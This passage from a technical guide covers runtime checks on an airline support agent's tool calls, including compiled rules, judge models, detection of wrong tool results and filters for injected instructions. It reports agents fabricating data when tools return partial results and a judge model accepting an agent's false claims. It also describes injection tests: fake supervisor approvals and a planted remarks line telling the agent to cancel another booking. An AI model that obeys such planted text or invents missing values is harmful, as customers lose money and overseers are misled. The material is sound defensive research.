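None of these guarantees covers the translation from English into a formal rule. On the PDDL planning benchmark mentioned earlier, which Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations kept the original meaning. If the formal rule is wrong, a proof shows only that the code follows the wrong rule, and people may trust the code more because of the proof. Dantas and colleagues call this the false-assurance problem.

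These percentages don't carry over directly to policies. Describing a planning problem involves listing every relevant object and its starting state, which is harder than choosing a condition from a fixed list. Dantas and colleagues also rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak. But similar mistakes occur in policies. The τ²-bench airline forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows cabin upgrades. NOMOS produced a rule that blocks both, because both use the same tool. In replay, that rule would have refused four upgrades that an audit found legitimate.

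The hand-written scoring rules had the same flaw, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it. Two people or two programs can misread a clause in the same way.

Missing rules seem to be a bigger problem than wrong ones. When Zwerdling and colleagues had GPT-4o link policy sentences to tools, 88% of its links were right, but it found only 77% of the links it should have. Adding unrelated policies to the document made its results worse. *NOMOS* cites a similar pattern for AgentSpec, where a model's rules for household robots had 96% precision but only 71% recall. A reviewer should therefore start from the policy and look for sentences that have no matching rule, because reading the generated rules alone won't show which ones are missing.

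Sometimes a rule written in English has no single correct translation into a check. For *NOMOS*, a stronger model reviewed 160 state-changing calls against the same clauses as the scoring rules, and the model's verdict differed from the rules' on 77. In 30 of these cases, the model got a fact wrong. For example, it called bookings made 23 hours earlier too old for the 24-hour window. Another 43 were differences of interpretation, most often over whether one "yes" can cover several changes. Verification can't settle these differences, so the airline has to decide what its rules mean and rewrite the unclear clauses.

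A practical way to review a rule is to show its owner concrete cases instead of formulas. For the 24-hour rule, these could include bookings made 23 hours, exactly 24 hours and 26 hours ago, a trip with one flight already flown, and a record with no time zone. Someone who can't read Datalog can still say what should happen in each case, and the answers become permanent tests.

### Keeping the rules up to date

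Rules change with the law, industry regulation and company practice. A session description from OWASP (2026), a software security foundation, calls enforcement a continuous operations problem rather than a one-time setup. Each rule therefore needs an owner and a version. Suppose that the airline extends its window to 48 hours for tickets bought from 1 March 2027. The new entry might look like this:

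```yaml
id: cancel-basic-economy
version: 2
clause: "Cancel basic economy only within 48 hours of purchase"
policy_owner: fares team
code_owner: agent platform team
tool: cancel_booking
applies_to: tickets purchased from 2027-03-01
missing_fact: block
tests: [47h, 48h, 49h, no_time_zone, bought_before_march]
```

The fares team decides what the clause means, and the platform team makes sure the code matches that interpretation. Neither team should change the limit alone. The old version stays active for tickets bought in February, so the gate has to select a version by purchase date. It should log that version with every verdict so that a refusal can still be explained six months later.

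The system prompt has to change at the same time. If it still states a 24-hour limit, the agent will turn away a customer whose ticket is 30 hours old without making a tool call for the gate to check.

Distributing the new rule can also fail. Zheng and colleagues tested a guard that read permissions from an outdated cache. With most of the models, 8.3% of decisions led to an unsafe write, the same rate as with no permission check. A guard that checked its conditions against the wrong record did worse, at 15.1%.

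Rules can also stop working even if the policy hasn't changed. An early set of NOMOS rules for office tasks looked for an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool calls it `recipients`, and the calendar and file tools have no such argument. Five of the set's six links between rules and tools therefore had no effect, and attacks succeeded about as often as with no gate. The developers then added a check that compares each rule's arguments with the tool's. A rule that never fires is easy to mistake for one that nobody has broken, so an airline should run such a check whenever someone renames a tool or an argument.

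Recompiling a policy costs little by comparison. The airline rules took 40 calls to a model that a company can run on its own servers, or $1.02 with a commercial model. NOMOS also repeats most of its structural checks each time it loads a rule file, which catches some mistakes in rules that people have edited by hand. Before a new version goes live, the airline should run it on recent conversations and have the fares team review every verdict that changed. For the move to 48 hours, the only verdicts that change should be those on cancelling basic economy tickets between 24 and 48 hours old. Any other change points to a mistake.

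## When should a language model judge an action instead of a fixed rule?

Checking the airline's 24-hour limit takes no judgment, because code can compare the two times. The comparison takes microseconds, gives the same answer whatever story the customer tells, and leaves a record that staff can audit. A judge model offers none of this reliably, so the airline should use code for any rule it can state as a formula over facts in its own records.

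Other rules depend on what somebody meant. In τ²-bench, the airline agent mustn't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and it needs an explicit "yes" before making any change. Code that searches the chat for the word "yes" would miss "sure, go ahead" and wrongly accept "yes, but what would I get back?" FORGE's published airline rules used keyword lists of this kind, according to *PolicyGuard*. A judge model can use the whole sentence to decide whether the customer agreed.

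*PolicyGuard* also splits the τ²-bench airline policy into 43 requirements and classes 29 of them as impossible to check from a tool call's arguments alone. Ten of those 29 don't need a judge, because an ordinary gate can check them with a database lookup. The other 19 (44% of all 43) depend at least partly on the conversation.

For those 19, better code doesn't help if it sees only the call. Let $A$ be the proposed call, $H$ the history before it, and $p(H, A)$ the probability that the call complies with the policy. The developers prove that the best possible check on $A$ alone has a higher expected squared error than the best check on both, by

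$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p(H, A) \mid A)\big]$$

Suppose half of all identical `cancel_booking` calls follow a real "yes" and half don't. Then $p$ is 1 or 0 equally often, the variance is 1/4, and a check that sees only the call can do no better than guess. The theorem is about missing information, so it doesn't guarantee that a judge model will use the conversation correctly.

### Google's plain-language rules

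Google began offering a commercial judge of this kind, called semantic governance policies, as a preview in 2026. An administrator writes a rule in ordinary English, such as a ban on automated refunds above $75. According to Google Cloud, a gateway intercepts each response from the agent's model and sends any proposed tool call to a policy engine, along with the rules and the chat history. A language model there applies the rules without translating them into a formal language and returns ALLOW or DENY. If the verdict is DENY, the agent receives a message with the reason instead of the tool call.

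A separate check compares the call with what the user asked for. It is on by default, works even if the company has written no rules, and can deny a call that breaks no rule. If the user asks for a calendar summary and the model proposes sending an email, the engine denies the email. Task Shield, a research defence against prompt injection, similarly requires every instruction and tool call to contribute to the user's task. These checks don't need to recognise what an attack looks like, but they have little to compare a call with when the request is vague. In one of Google's examples, the user tells the agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can", and many actions could count as processing an email.

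*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's main example, a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The example has one rule, which allows unreleased quarterly results to go only to company addresses.

| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | ALLOW | The recipient has a company address |
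| Email them to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account | DENY | The rule forbids it |
| Delete the drafts in a Forecasts folder, as hidden text in a planning document instructs | DENY | The user didn't ask for it, and no rule allows deletions |

Code could easily check an email's recipient address. It is harder to decide whether the email contains unreleased results, particularly if the agent has paraphrased them, and a language model judge is better than code at this.

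Deepti Sehrawat, a Google software engineer quoted by Pogorelec, warns that verdicts may vary and recommends starting in dry-run mode. In this mode, the engine logs a verdict and a reason for every tool call but blocks nothing, according to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*. The airline's fares team could read a few weeks of these logs before the airline enforces anything. The team should sample the ALLOW verdicts as well as the denials, because violations the judge missed are logged as ALLOW.

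The engine doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece while the model is still generating them. Google Cloud tells developers to turn streaming off, which would make customers of a support chat wait for each complete reply. It warns that leaving streaming on can produce an error or no verdict. No verdict is worse, because the airline might believe it has a working gate. The airline should test the setup with a call that the engine ought to deny.

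According to Google Cloud, hard numbers work better in a judge's rules than words like "reasonable" or "expensive". This weakens the case for judges somewhat, because code could also enforce many of the rules a judge applies best. The judge also has fewer facts than a database gate. It decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules, so Sehrawat advises putting facts such as the earnings date in the instructions. For the airline, the judge would have the purchase time only if the agent had already looked it up, and it would then have to work out the booking's age itself.

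A more serious problem appears in one of Google's examples, where a rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. Google Cloud says the engine allows the campaign once the user writes that a named vice president has approved it. That may be fine for a trusted employee, but an airline customer could just as easily write that a supervisor has approved a refund. Approvals should come from a system that the person asking can't write to.

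### How much does a judge improve an agent?

PolicyGuard offers better evidence on accuracy. It places a judge before every state-changing call and lets read-only calls through. When the airline sets up the system, a language model converts the policy into a checklist for each tool. At runtime, the judge receives the proposed call, the checklist, the full policy and the conversation. It marks each item as met or not met, then passes the call or blocks it with a short message about what to do next. The checklist is advisory, so the judge can pass a call with an unmet item if the policy doesn't require that item in the situation.

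*PolicyGuard* reports results on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, each run four times with the same model as agent and judge. It compares the judge with no gate and with the generated code guards of Zwerdling and colleagues. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded in all four runs.

| Model | No gate | Code guards | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
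| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The improvement came almost entirely from the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse. With the judge, all three agents refused correctly every time. On the 26 tasks that required a change, the judge made no clear difference, but the code guards cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's success from 50% to 19%, mainly by blocking legitimate changes.

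These code guards are only one kind of fixed rule. The comparison didn't include hand-written gates that read the database, such as those of Reddy and colleagues, so it doesn't show that judges beat fixed rules in general. The gains were also much smaller in retail and telecom, where GPT 5.4 solved just one more task per domain.

The judge needed the conversation to find evidence of confirmation. A simpler version of the judge, which had the policy but no checklist, succeeded on 26% of the 104 runs that required a change. When the developers removed the conversation from that version, none of those runs succeeded, because the judge could no longer find any evidence of confirmation and so couldn't approve anything.

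Some earlier designs give part of the judge's work to code. GuardAgent has a language model write and run checking code for each request. ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents, attaches probabilities to them, and has a model reason over the result while the agent works. Neither is a natural fit for tasks where a customer must say "yes". *PolicyGuard* notes that GuardAgent's code can't read the conversation history, and that ShieldAgent was tested only on web tasks, with no customer to talk to.

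### Small questions, combined by a rule

A middle course is to ask the judge only small factual questions and let code turn the answers into a verdict. *Think Before You Act* (2026), published in October, describes a gate called JevAct that does this. Before deployment, a large model compiles the policy into yes/no questions for each state-changing tool, a Boolean rule that combines the answers, and ordinary code for dates, amounts and counts. The questions for cancelling an airline booking include these, slightly reworded:

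- Do tool results show that this booking belongs to the customer?
- Was the booking made within the last 24 hours, according to tool results?
- Did the customer ask to cancel, and not just inquire about it?
- Did the agent list the details, and did the customer explicitly say yes?

The Boolean rule is needed because any one of several grounds can justify a cancellation, as in the earlier `may_cancel` formula.

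At runtime, the code checks what it can from tool results, and a decision model called Kev answers the questions. Kev is cheap because it returns a probability for each possible answer instead of generating text. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, judging cost about $0.0017 per task with Kev, compared with $0.0231 with GPT-4.1.

An answer counts as "no" only if Kev assigns "yes" a probability of 0.05 or less. If Kev assigns a probability of 0.30 that the customer confirmed the cancellation, the gate treats it as confirmed. This avoids false blocks but lets doubtful calls through. The airline would probably want a stricter threshold for refunds.

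The agent may revise a call that JevAct flags, but after two flags the next proposal runs without a check, so JevAct isn't a strict gate in this respect either. The developers chose this so that a mistaken check can't block the agent forever. It also means that an agent that keeps trying to cancel the 26-hour booking could succeed on the third attempt. After two flags, the airline should send the case to a person instead.

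*Think Before You Act* tests the gate on several agents, running each task three times. On telecom tasks, the share solved in all three runs rose for all eight agents, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. Much of the gain probably comes from a second check, which looks for untried troubleshooting steps when the agent is about to give up. On airline tasks, where only the check on state-changing calls was active, four agents improved and two got worse.

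A test of the parts suggests that code did most of the work in the airline domain. These figures are for GPT-4.1, with one run per task:

| Configuration | Success |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every state-changing call sent back once, without checking it | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code checks only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |

The four-point difference between code alone and the full gate amounts to two tasks, so it is unclear how much the judge contributed. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending every such call back for a second look helped as much as the full gate. Some of the benefit credited to judges may therefore come from getting a second attempt.

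The telecom gain is also fragile. It disappeared when the developers used a different model to play the customer. The change was then −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to 4.4).

Checking calls against questions compiled from a policy can also miss errors. Of 260 labelled calls, 101 were wrong, but 42 of those violated none of the compiled questions, because the questions covered the policy but not the details of what the customer wanted. The developers also removed 17 of the 86 airline questions because Kev too often reported a violation on logged calls. That filter used no labels, so it may have removed sound questions about rules that agents often break, along with badly worded ones. Someone at the airline should read the removed questions before the gate goes live.

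### Four objections to judges

A fixed rule is much more consistent than a model judge, whose verdicts can vary, but adding a judge doesn't necessarily make the whole system less consistent. In *PolicyGuard*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average success per run barely changed with the judge (70.0% to 69.5%), but the share of tasks it solved in all four runs rose by 12 percentage points. The judge seems to have triggered the same checks in each run, which the agent did not do on its own.

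The judge still gave some odd verdicts. In one run it rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer hadn't replied with the single word "yes". Gemini solved that task in all four runs without a gate, but in only one of four with the judge. Before launch, the airline can send the judge the same recorded calls several times and count how often the verdict changes.

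*A judge built on the same model as the agent might make the same mistakes.* Two cases in PolicyGuard look like this. In one, the judge accepted the agent's false claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference. In the other, the judge accepted the agent's false claim that a certain flight existed. The tools rejected both calls, so no harm followed, but a tool that enforced policy less strictly might have run them.

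A separate judge is still better than asking the agent to check itself. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, it solved 50% of tasks in all four runs, compared with 46% without a review and 58% with a separate judge. That test covered only one model and one way of asking it to review its calls. A judge from another vendor might help further, but it may still make the same errors. *Think Before You Act* cites work by Rao and Callison-Burch on a decision model similar to Kev, whose mistakes overlapped with those of ordinary judge models. In both PolicyGuard cases, it is safer to have code look up the balance and the flight.

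*Planted text can reach the judge.* *PolicyGuard* tests three kinds of manipulation on the 24 refusal tasks, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and judge. The figures are the share of tasks in which the agent behaved correctly in all four runs.

| Manipulation | No gate | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 100% |
| The customer claims that a supervisor has approved the request | 75.0% | 87.5% |
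| The customer claims to have completed the required steps earlier | 70.8% | 95.8% |
| A note in tool results states that an administrator has approved everything | 66.7% | 91.7% |

The judge helped in every case but lost some accuracy in each. With the planted note, 2 of 96 runs with the judge still included a forbidden change, compared with 11 of 96 without the judge. A review found that the note hadn't caused either of the two.

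This is only weak evidence of safety, because the developers tried one fixed wording. The judge's main protection is an instruction to trust tool results over the customer's claims, but a line planted in a booking's remarks field arrives as a tool result. Asking the judge a small question is a better defence than giving it a general instruction. To decide whether the customer agreed to a cancellation, the judge needs only the agent's description of it and the customer's reply. If the software leaves out the booking record, the remarks field can't directly influence the answer.

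*Each check adds delay.* In PolicyGuard's tests, a passed check took a median of 7.9 seconds with GPT 5.4 and 19.2 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mean task time rose by 40% for GPT 5.4, 49% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66% for Gemini, including the extra conversation after a block. *NOMOS*, in which Yu, Kim and Choi of the company Corners present their rule compiler, reports a 74% rise in running time for their own reimplementation of PolicyGuard. The reimplementation made 347 model calls in 250 airline runs, while their own gate makes none. They have an interest in the comparison, but their figure is not far from the 66% that PolicyGuard reported for Gemini.

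A smaller judge reduces the delay. With GPT-5.4-mini judging GPT 5.4, the median check took 2.6 seconds, and tasks took about as long as with no judge. The agent solved 52% of tasks in all four runs, which is lower than with the full-size judge but above the 46% with no judge.

### A division of labour for the airline

The airline can assign each question according to where the answer is.

| Question about the call | Who decides | Where the answer is |
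|---|---|---|
| Is this the customer's booking, and is it at most 24 hours old? | Fixed rule | The database, the login session and the clock |
| Does the refund go to the original card, and is it the first one? | Fixed rule | The payment record and the call log |
| Did the customer ask to cancel, or only what it would cost? | Judge | The customer's messages |
| Did the customer agree to this exact change? | Judge, or a fixed rule if the customer presses a button | The agent's description and the reply |
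| Does an emergency justify an exception? | A person, after the judge flags the request | The customer's account and any documents |

The fixed rules should run first, and the judge should see only the calls that pass them:

$$\text{allow} = \text{rules pass} \land \text{judge passes}$$

The judge can then add a block but can't lift one, so persuading it never gets a late cancellation approved. The drawback is more false blocks. If the rules wrongly block a share $r$ of legitimate calls and the judge wrongly blocks a share $j$, together they can block up to $r + j$.

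The age rule rejects `cancel_booking` for the 26-hour-old booking, so the judge never runs. The agent explains the limit and moves on to the seat preference, which has its own check at the memory write. If the customer replies that a parent is in hospital, the judge can flag a possible exception and pass the conversation to a member of staff. It shouldn't grant the exception, because the domain policy doesn't let the agent make exceptions.

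Now suppose the booking is 20 hours old and the agent has described the cancellation. The customer replies, "Okay, and what would I get back?" The booking passes every rule, but the customer hasn't agreed to cancel. The judge should detect this and have the agent answer the question and ask again. After a clear "yes", the agent cancels the booking and the refund follows, with the judge adding a few seconds' delay. If the judge times out, the booking stays as it is and the case goes to a person, along with the time of the customer's request, so that a slow verifier doesn't make the customer miss the 24-hour window.

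## How can wrong or missing tool results be detected?

The fixed rules and judges described so far take most of their facts from tool results. A correct rule therefore still gives the wrong verdict if its facts are wrong, as with the missing time zone that makes a 26-hour-old booking look 21 hours old. No attacker is involved. (Instructions that someone plants in a result are a separate problem and need other checks.)

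A visible fault comes with an error, such as a timeout. In a silent fault, the call succeeds and returns something well formed but wrong.

| Fault | Example for the airline | Visible or silent | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | `get_booking` doesn't answer | Visible | The error itself |
| Empty result | The payment service is down, and the refund lookup returns an empty list | Silent | An explicit "no data" state |
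| Stale cache | The record omits a refund made an hour ago | Silent | The time at which the data was last correct |
| Swapped record | The fare belongs to another passenger | Silent | An identity match or a second source |
| Wrong unit | The purchase time has no time zone, or the fare is in cents | Silent | An output schema or a range test |
| Corrupted value | A fare of $180 becomes $250 | Silent | A consistency test or a second source |

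### Why agents catch errors and miss wrong values

An agent can detect a timeout by reading the error message, but to detect a wrong fare it has to compare the fare with other relevant information, which it often lacks.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured the difference in 1,920 runs of 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. The test software injected at most one fault per run, which could be a timeout, a tool that had disappeared, a renamed parameter, or a result with the right format but the wrong content, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. A judge model then read the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

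| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% |
| Timeout | 91.6% |

Agents noticed the three visible faults equally often, although the faults require different responses. The rate for corrupted values probably overstates agents' ability to detect them, since agents also reported problems in about a quarter of the runs where the call had worked.

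The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an instruction-following model from the same family. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. There was no clear difference in how often the two types recovered. But the judge saw only what the agent wrote after the call, so a model that noticed a problem and didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

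Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models plausible but wrong tool results and checked their final answers. The reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer wrong results than the ordinary versions. When the reasoning versions did adopt a wrong calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases. Reasoning models therefore seem able to detect a fault and still pass on the wrong value.

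Across 14 models, agents adopted 68.0% of the wrong search results, 40.1% of the false claims in another model's summaries and 35.5% of the wrong calculations. Only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a wrong search result or calculation included a warning. Four larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, still adopted about half of the wrong search results. None of the four is among the newest models, so the current rate may be lower.

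Telling the agent to check tool results helps only a little. Kraishan told two models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, and detection of corrupted values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Yang and colleagues gave a more specific instruction to investigate conflicting results with further tool calls. This reduced adoption of wrong calculations from 40.2% to 30.4% and of wrong search results from 75.4% to 70.0%.

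### When missing data becomes an invented answer

If a tool returns only some of the data, an agent may make up the missing part. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, using real files, databases and a local web server. They ran four agents on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, in 2,100 faulted runs. Every task had another way to get the answer. They counted it as fabrication if the agent stated wrong or unsupported values, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

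| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so a high success rate doesn't guarantee honest failures.

Agents fabricated most often when a tool returned partial data, in 38.3% of runs. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. When a tool refused permission, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%.

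Kaynar and colleagues then changed only what the tool returned at the same point in the task, to separate the effect of a result's content from that of the fault type. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. They rarely questioned partial data. The agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data.

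When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Telling the agents never to invent values lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall but didn't help with partial data, presumably because the agents didn't know that anything was missing.

The study also tested a monitor, a second, stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that could send the agent corrections once an error had appeared. Before an answer was accepted, ordinary code checked that at least one of its main values appeared in a tool result, and recomputed simple totals. A final model call checked that the answer addressed the original question. Correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Supervision averaged 6.4 model calls per run, compared with 11 steps by the agent.

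The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It did not intervene in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs because it acts only after a visible error. The code checks also miss these cases, since $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. If the tool also reported the number of matching rows, a simple comparison would reveal the gap, for example when 60 rows match but only 30 are returned.

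The practical lesson is to turn silent gaps into visible ones. An empty list of refunds could mean that the airline has issued none or that the payment service didn't answer. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, tested this confusion in ten scenarios, and on average their five agents handled only 4.2 of them correctly. For the airline, the wrong reading could lead to a second refund. The tool should instead return something like this:

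```json
{
  "status": "no_data",
  "reason": "payment service timed out",
  "refunds": null
}
```

The software can then block `issue_refund` and keep the data marked as missing until the agent obtains it or tells the customer it is unavailable.

### Another passenger's fare

Suppose the customer bought the booking 20 hours ago for $180, and the airline's rules still allow a cancellation and a full refund. `get_booking` returns the right booking number, name and purchase time, but a cache has mixed up two records, so it returns another passenger's fare of $310. The agent is about to refund $130 too much.

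| Check | Catches the wrong fare? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output schema | No | 310 is a valid amount |
| Range test | No | $310 is a normal fare |
| Identity match | No | The booking number and name are correct |
| Consistency test on the fare breakdown | Only sometimes | If the cache swapped the taxes and base fare too, they still add up to $310 |
| Provenance | No | The amount did come from `get_booking` |
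| Same lookup again | Not while the cache is wrong | It returns the same $310 |
| Comparison with the card payment | Yes | The payment record shows $180 |

The schema check can still catch other faults. The Model Context Protocol (2025), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool publish a schema for its results and recommends that the receiving software check the results against it. If the airline's schema requires a time zone in every purchase time, the check catches the error that turned 26 hours into 21. A range test would catch a fare listed as $18,000 that was really 18,000 cents.

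The identity match would catch the error if the cache had returned the other passenger's whole record. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a fault of this kind from 2023, when a bug sometimes made a cache return another user's data. The data appeared valid because it had the expected type. OpenAI fixed the bug and added checks that cached data matches the user requesting it.

A judge model has the same difficulty as the agent. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge that checks whether each tool result completes the planned step, whether the arguments fit the user's request, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the call respected constraints such as business rules. The judge receives the result, the planned step and the tool's schema. None of these contains the price the customer paid, so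 the judge would probably approve the $310.

The comparison with the card payment works because the payment record doesn't depend on the cache. For a full refund, the rule is

$$\text{refund} = \text{amount charged} - \text{amount already refunded}$$

An upper limit alone wouldn't be enough. If the other passenger's fare had been $90, a $90 refund would stay under the limit but leave the customer $90 short.

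### Reading back after a write

Soteria, the plan verifier described earlier, can require an agent to read data back after writing it. Whether this catches an error also depends on what the software compares. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* gives each write a postcondition that must cover all its intended effects, because checking only that a record exists would accept one with half its fields missing.

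In the invoice example, the postcondition compares the stored amount with the amount in the agent's call. This catches a database that saves the wrong amount, but it would approve the airline's mistaken refund because the agent requested $310 and the system paid $310. The airline's postcondition should compare the refund with the payment record instead of the agent's call, and require exactly one refund to the original card.

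A check on whether a refund went through can return true, false or unknown. It needs "unknown" because a lookup just after the refund may read an old copy of the data, and returning "false" could then trigger a second refund. A safer design returns "unknown", waits and reads again, and refers the case to a person if the result is still unclear.

A simulation tested this approach with Gemini Flash-Lite and 25 runs per setting. At the highest fault rate, success in activating a customer account rose from 64% to 100% when the software verified the state before retrying. The share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 72% to 20%. In a separate comparison, checking without retrying did slightly better than checking and then retrying, but there were too few runs to tell whether the difference was real. This supports the earlier advice to leave a repeated refund to a person.

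### Why a second lookup can fail

A retry works well after a timeout. In Mazumder and Lia's tests, retries raised the number of timeout scenarios the weakest agent handled from three of ten to all ten. With stale data, each remedy they tried led to correct handling in only three or four of ten scenarios.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, built the benchmark ToxicBench. An agent answers questions about small data tables, and a program between the agent and its tools changes some of the results. The tables themselves stay correct, so the agent can still find the right answer. For example, a tool might report the right top revenue, $450,000, but attach it to the wrong store. A range test can't catch this because the amount is correct.

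With a GPT model on 118 tasks, the false results lowered success by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent framework. Tao and Yin then tested remedies with Claude Haiku 4.5, changing only the first suitable result in each run:

| Method | Success with a false result |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| A fresh second attempt | 100% |
| A second attempt that checks the first answer | 90% |
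| The same, with a checklist of common errors | 97% |

The fresh attempt did so well largely because later calls could return true data. The third method's weak result may partly reflect errors in the automatic scoring. In a sample that people also graded, the automatic scoring marked four of that method's 20 correct answers as wrong.

Tao and Yin next let the program falsify later results too. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a relevant check and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check had also returned false data. In a smaller test on public tables, agents with clean data were right in 48 of 48 runs when they started again and in 47 of 48 when they reviewed their first answer. When every relevant value was false, neither method ever succeeded.

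The number of lookups therefore matters less than what they have in common. Suppose that each of two lookups is wrong with probability $p$, and that a share $s$ of those errors comes from a component they share, such as a cache. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) \approx sp + \big((1-s)p\big)^2$$

If each lookup is wrong 1% of the time ($p$ = 1%) and the errors are independent, both lookups are wrong in about 1 in 10,000 cases. If half the errors come from the shared cache, both are wrong in about 1 in 200.

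In the airline example, calling `get_booking` again reads the same cache. Querying the booking database directly avoids the cache but not an error in the database. The card payment is a source separate from both. ToxicBench doesn't measure how well such a source works, because every check in its main tasks relies on the same tables.

### When two sources disagree

The verifier first has to decide whether there is a real conflict. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts contradictory facts and significantly different numbers or dates as conflicts, but not differences in wording or detail. For example, a card payment of $180 is consistent with a base fare of $150 if the taxes were $30, but it conflicts with a total fare of $310.

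Letting the acting model settle the conflict would be risky. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open-weight models two pieces of evidence that pointed to opposite answers. The models followed newer evidence more consistently than they followed notes about reliability, and evidence placed later in the prompt tended to have more influence. When a forecasting tool contradicted correct measurements earlier in the prompt, some models were almost never right.

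Models can also trust tools too little. *When to Trust Tools* (2026) reports that in maths tasks, models that answered wrongly had sided with their own reasoning in over half of their conflicts with a tool. A general instruction to trust tools more, or to trust them less, would therefore fix some errors and cause others. Reliability labels don't solve this either. When Yang and colleagues labelled false search results as low in reliability, the rate at which models adopted them fell only from 75.4% to 70.3%.

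It is better for the airline to decide in advance which source to trust for each fact, such as the payment record for what the customer paid and the ticketing record for when they bought the ticket. A majority vote would be worse, because three systems that read the same faulty cache would outvote the payment record. For facts that change, the verifier should compare when the data was correct, not when the agent fetched it, because a cached record fetched a second ago may be older than a payment record fetched an hour ago.

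In the fare example, the verifier can replace $310 with $180 and log the mismatch so staff can look for other customers affected by the cache. If the payment record is unavailable or shows something unexpected, such as a payment split between a card and a voucher, the verifier should block the refund and pass the case to a person.

The verifier should run this comparison as soon as `get_booking` returns, before the agent cancels anything. If the fare came from another passenger's record, the purchase time may have too, and the booking could be 26 hours old. The verifier should check the purchase time against the ticketing record before it allows the cancellation.

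## How can instructions hidden in tool results be stopped?

A tool result can be accurate and still be dangerous. In the earlier example, a travel agency planted a line in a booking's remarks field telling the AI agent to cancel the customer's other booking, bought three hours ago. The purchase time, fare and name are all correct, so comparing them with a second source reveals no error.

The line can work because a language model reads data and instructions in a single stream of text. The surrounding software labels each part as system prompt, user message or tool result, but the model has only learned to give these labels different weight. Nothing in its design stops a sentence in a tool result from acting as a command. A conventional booking program can safely store and display the same line because it never executes the contents of that field.

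A defence can remove the instruction before the model reads it, or leave the text in place and restrict what it can cause, as the gates described earlier do when they refuse the resulting call. Most checks on observations try to remove the instruction.

### Flagging suspect text

The check that takes the least compute is a trained classifier. The software withholds any tool result that the classifier scores above a threshold. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested one on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. The attack success rate fell from 57.7% to 8.0%, but the share of harmless tasks solved also fell, from 83.0% to 41.5%. The paper also added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench's customer-service tasks. The classifier stopped every attack there, but the agent solved only 6.9% of harmless tasks, down from 51.7%.

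A classifier can discard useful text along with the suspect part. If it withholds the whole booking record because of one line in the remarks, the agent cannot tell how old the booking is. Classifiers also flag helpful instructions as hostile. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which the agent meets at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The agent completed almost none of these tasks with either of two common classifiers.

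Classifiers are at least fast. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) found in *CausalArmor* that two classifiers added 4% to 22% to the running time of harmless tasks.

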